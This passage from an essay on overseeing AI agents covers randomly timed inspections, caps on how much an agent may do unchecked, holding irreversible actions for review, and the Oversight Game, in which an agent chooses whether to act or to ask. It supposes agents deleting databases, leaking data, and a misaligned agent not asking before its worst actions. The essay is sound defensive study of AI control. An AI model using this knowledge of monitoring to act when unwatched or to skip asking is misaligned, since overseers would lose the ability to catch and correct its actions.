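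Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that the best timing depends on the worker's task. In their model, a worker can neglect a long project, inspections reveal past neglect, and a worker who fails an inspection loses the job. If the main task is to avoid a disaster, random inspections give the most deterrence for a given budget. Neglect may cause a disaster that ends the project before a distant inspection arrives, so the worker has less to fear from a distant inspection than from one that could come at any moment. If the main task is to achieve a breakthrough, regular dates work better, because neglect makes the project last longer and the worker expects to be there for the inspection.

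This assumes that an inspection always reveals neglect. If inspections can miss neglect, a second inspection straight after a clean one will rarely show anything new. The best plan for preventing disasters is then to wait a fixed time after each inspection and choose the time of the next one at random after that, or to inspect at regular intervals if inspections are very unreliable.

A coding company mostly fears disasters from its agent, such as a deleted database or a leak, so randomly timed checks suit it. The deterrence in the model also depends on the worker wanting to keep the job. Random timing is still useful with an agent that doesn't care about that, because the agent can't learn when someone will check.

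### Limits on what the agent may do unchecked

The company can also start from the number of reviews it can do and calculate how much work to allow the agent. Suppose it is willing to let ten harmful actions a year go uncaught, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. With 120 random thirty-minute reviews a day, it can allow the agent about 2,850 actions a day, and using the screen raises that to about 6,000. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap of this kind on how much AI labour a company may deploy, which rises as the company verifies more of the work or the system becomes better aligned.

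The company can set its strictest limit on irreversible actions. If it allows 120 of them a day and holds each one for a thirty-minute review, effective coverage of those actions is 90%, and the review happens before any damage is done. This slows the agent and takes up all of the reviewers' time.

Other limits need no reviewer. If the company lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 each and $5,000 a day in total, it can't lose more than $5,000 a day on refunds, even if every one is wrong. The company can then set a sensible budget for checking refunds by comparing the cost of the checks with that maximum loss. Caps are harder to set for harms that can't easily be measured in dollars or added up. For example, a single email can leak everything the agent has permission to read.

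### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An AI system may know best which of its actions are risky. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a system that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change or stop an action only if the system asks and the human chooses to oversee.

In the main version, the system and the human receive the same reward. It falls by a large amount when an unsafe action goes ahead, and by a small amount whenever the system asks or the human oversees. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight removes the danger, it is worth the combined penalty of 0.2 whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4%. This is the same comparison of harm and cost as in the rule for the size of the budget, except that the system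 now helps to make it.

Overman and Bayati prove that, if a safe way of working exists, some safe combination of behaviours uses the least oversight, and neither the human nor the system can reduce oversight further alone without giving up safety. They also prove that, in a wider class of games where the two sides' rewards are linked but not identical, the human does not lose when the system gains by acting instead of asking, provided the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

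They first tested the idea by placing the system on a simulated grid with patches of lava that were absent from its training. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the system by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and intervened in about 28% of steps.

In a more realistic test, the system used tools such as email and smart locks, and some instructions left out important details. It learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model, trained alongside the first, played the human. It didn't get tired or approve requests without reading them, so the figures don't show how well people would respond.

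The guarantee also depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. If each side's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to a small amount at every step, and both sides discount each future step by 1%, the human can lose 400 times that amount from a decision to act. An agent with entirely different goals has no reason to ask before its worst actions.

Having the agent ask questions is therefore a good way to reduce the attention overseers give to honest mistakes, if they have some way to tell whether it asks when it should. The coding company could have its reviewers look at the agent's questions first and draw the 24 spot checks from the actions the agent took without asking.
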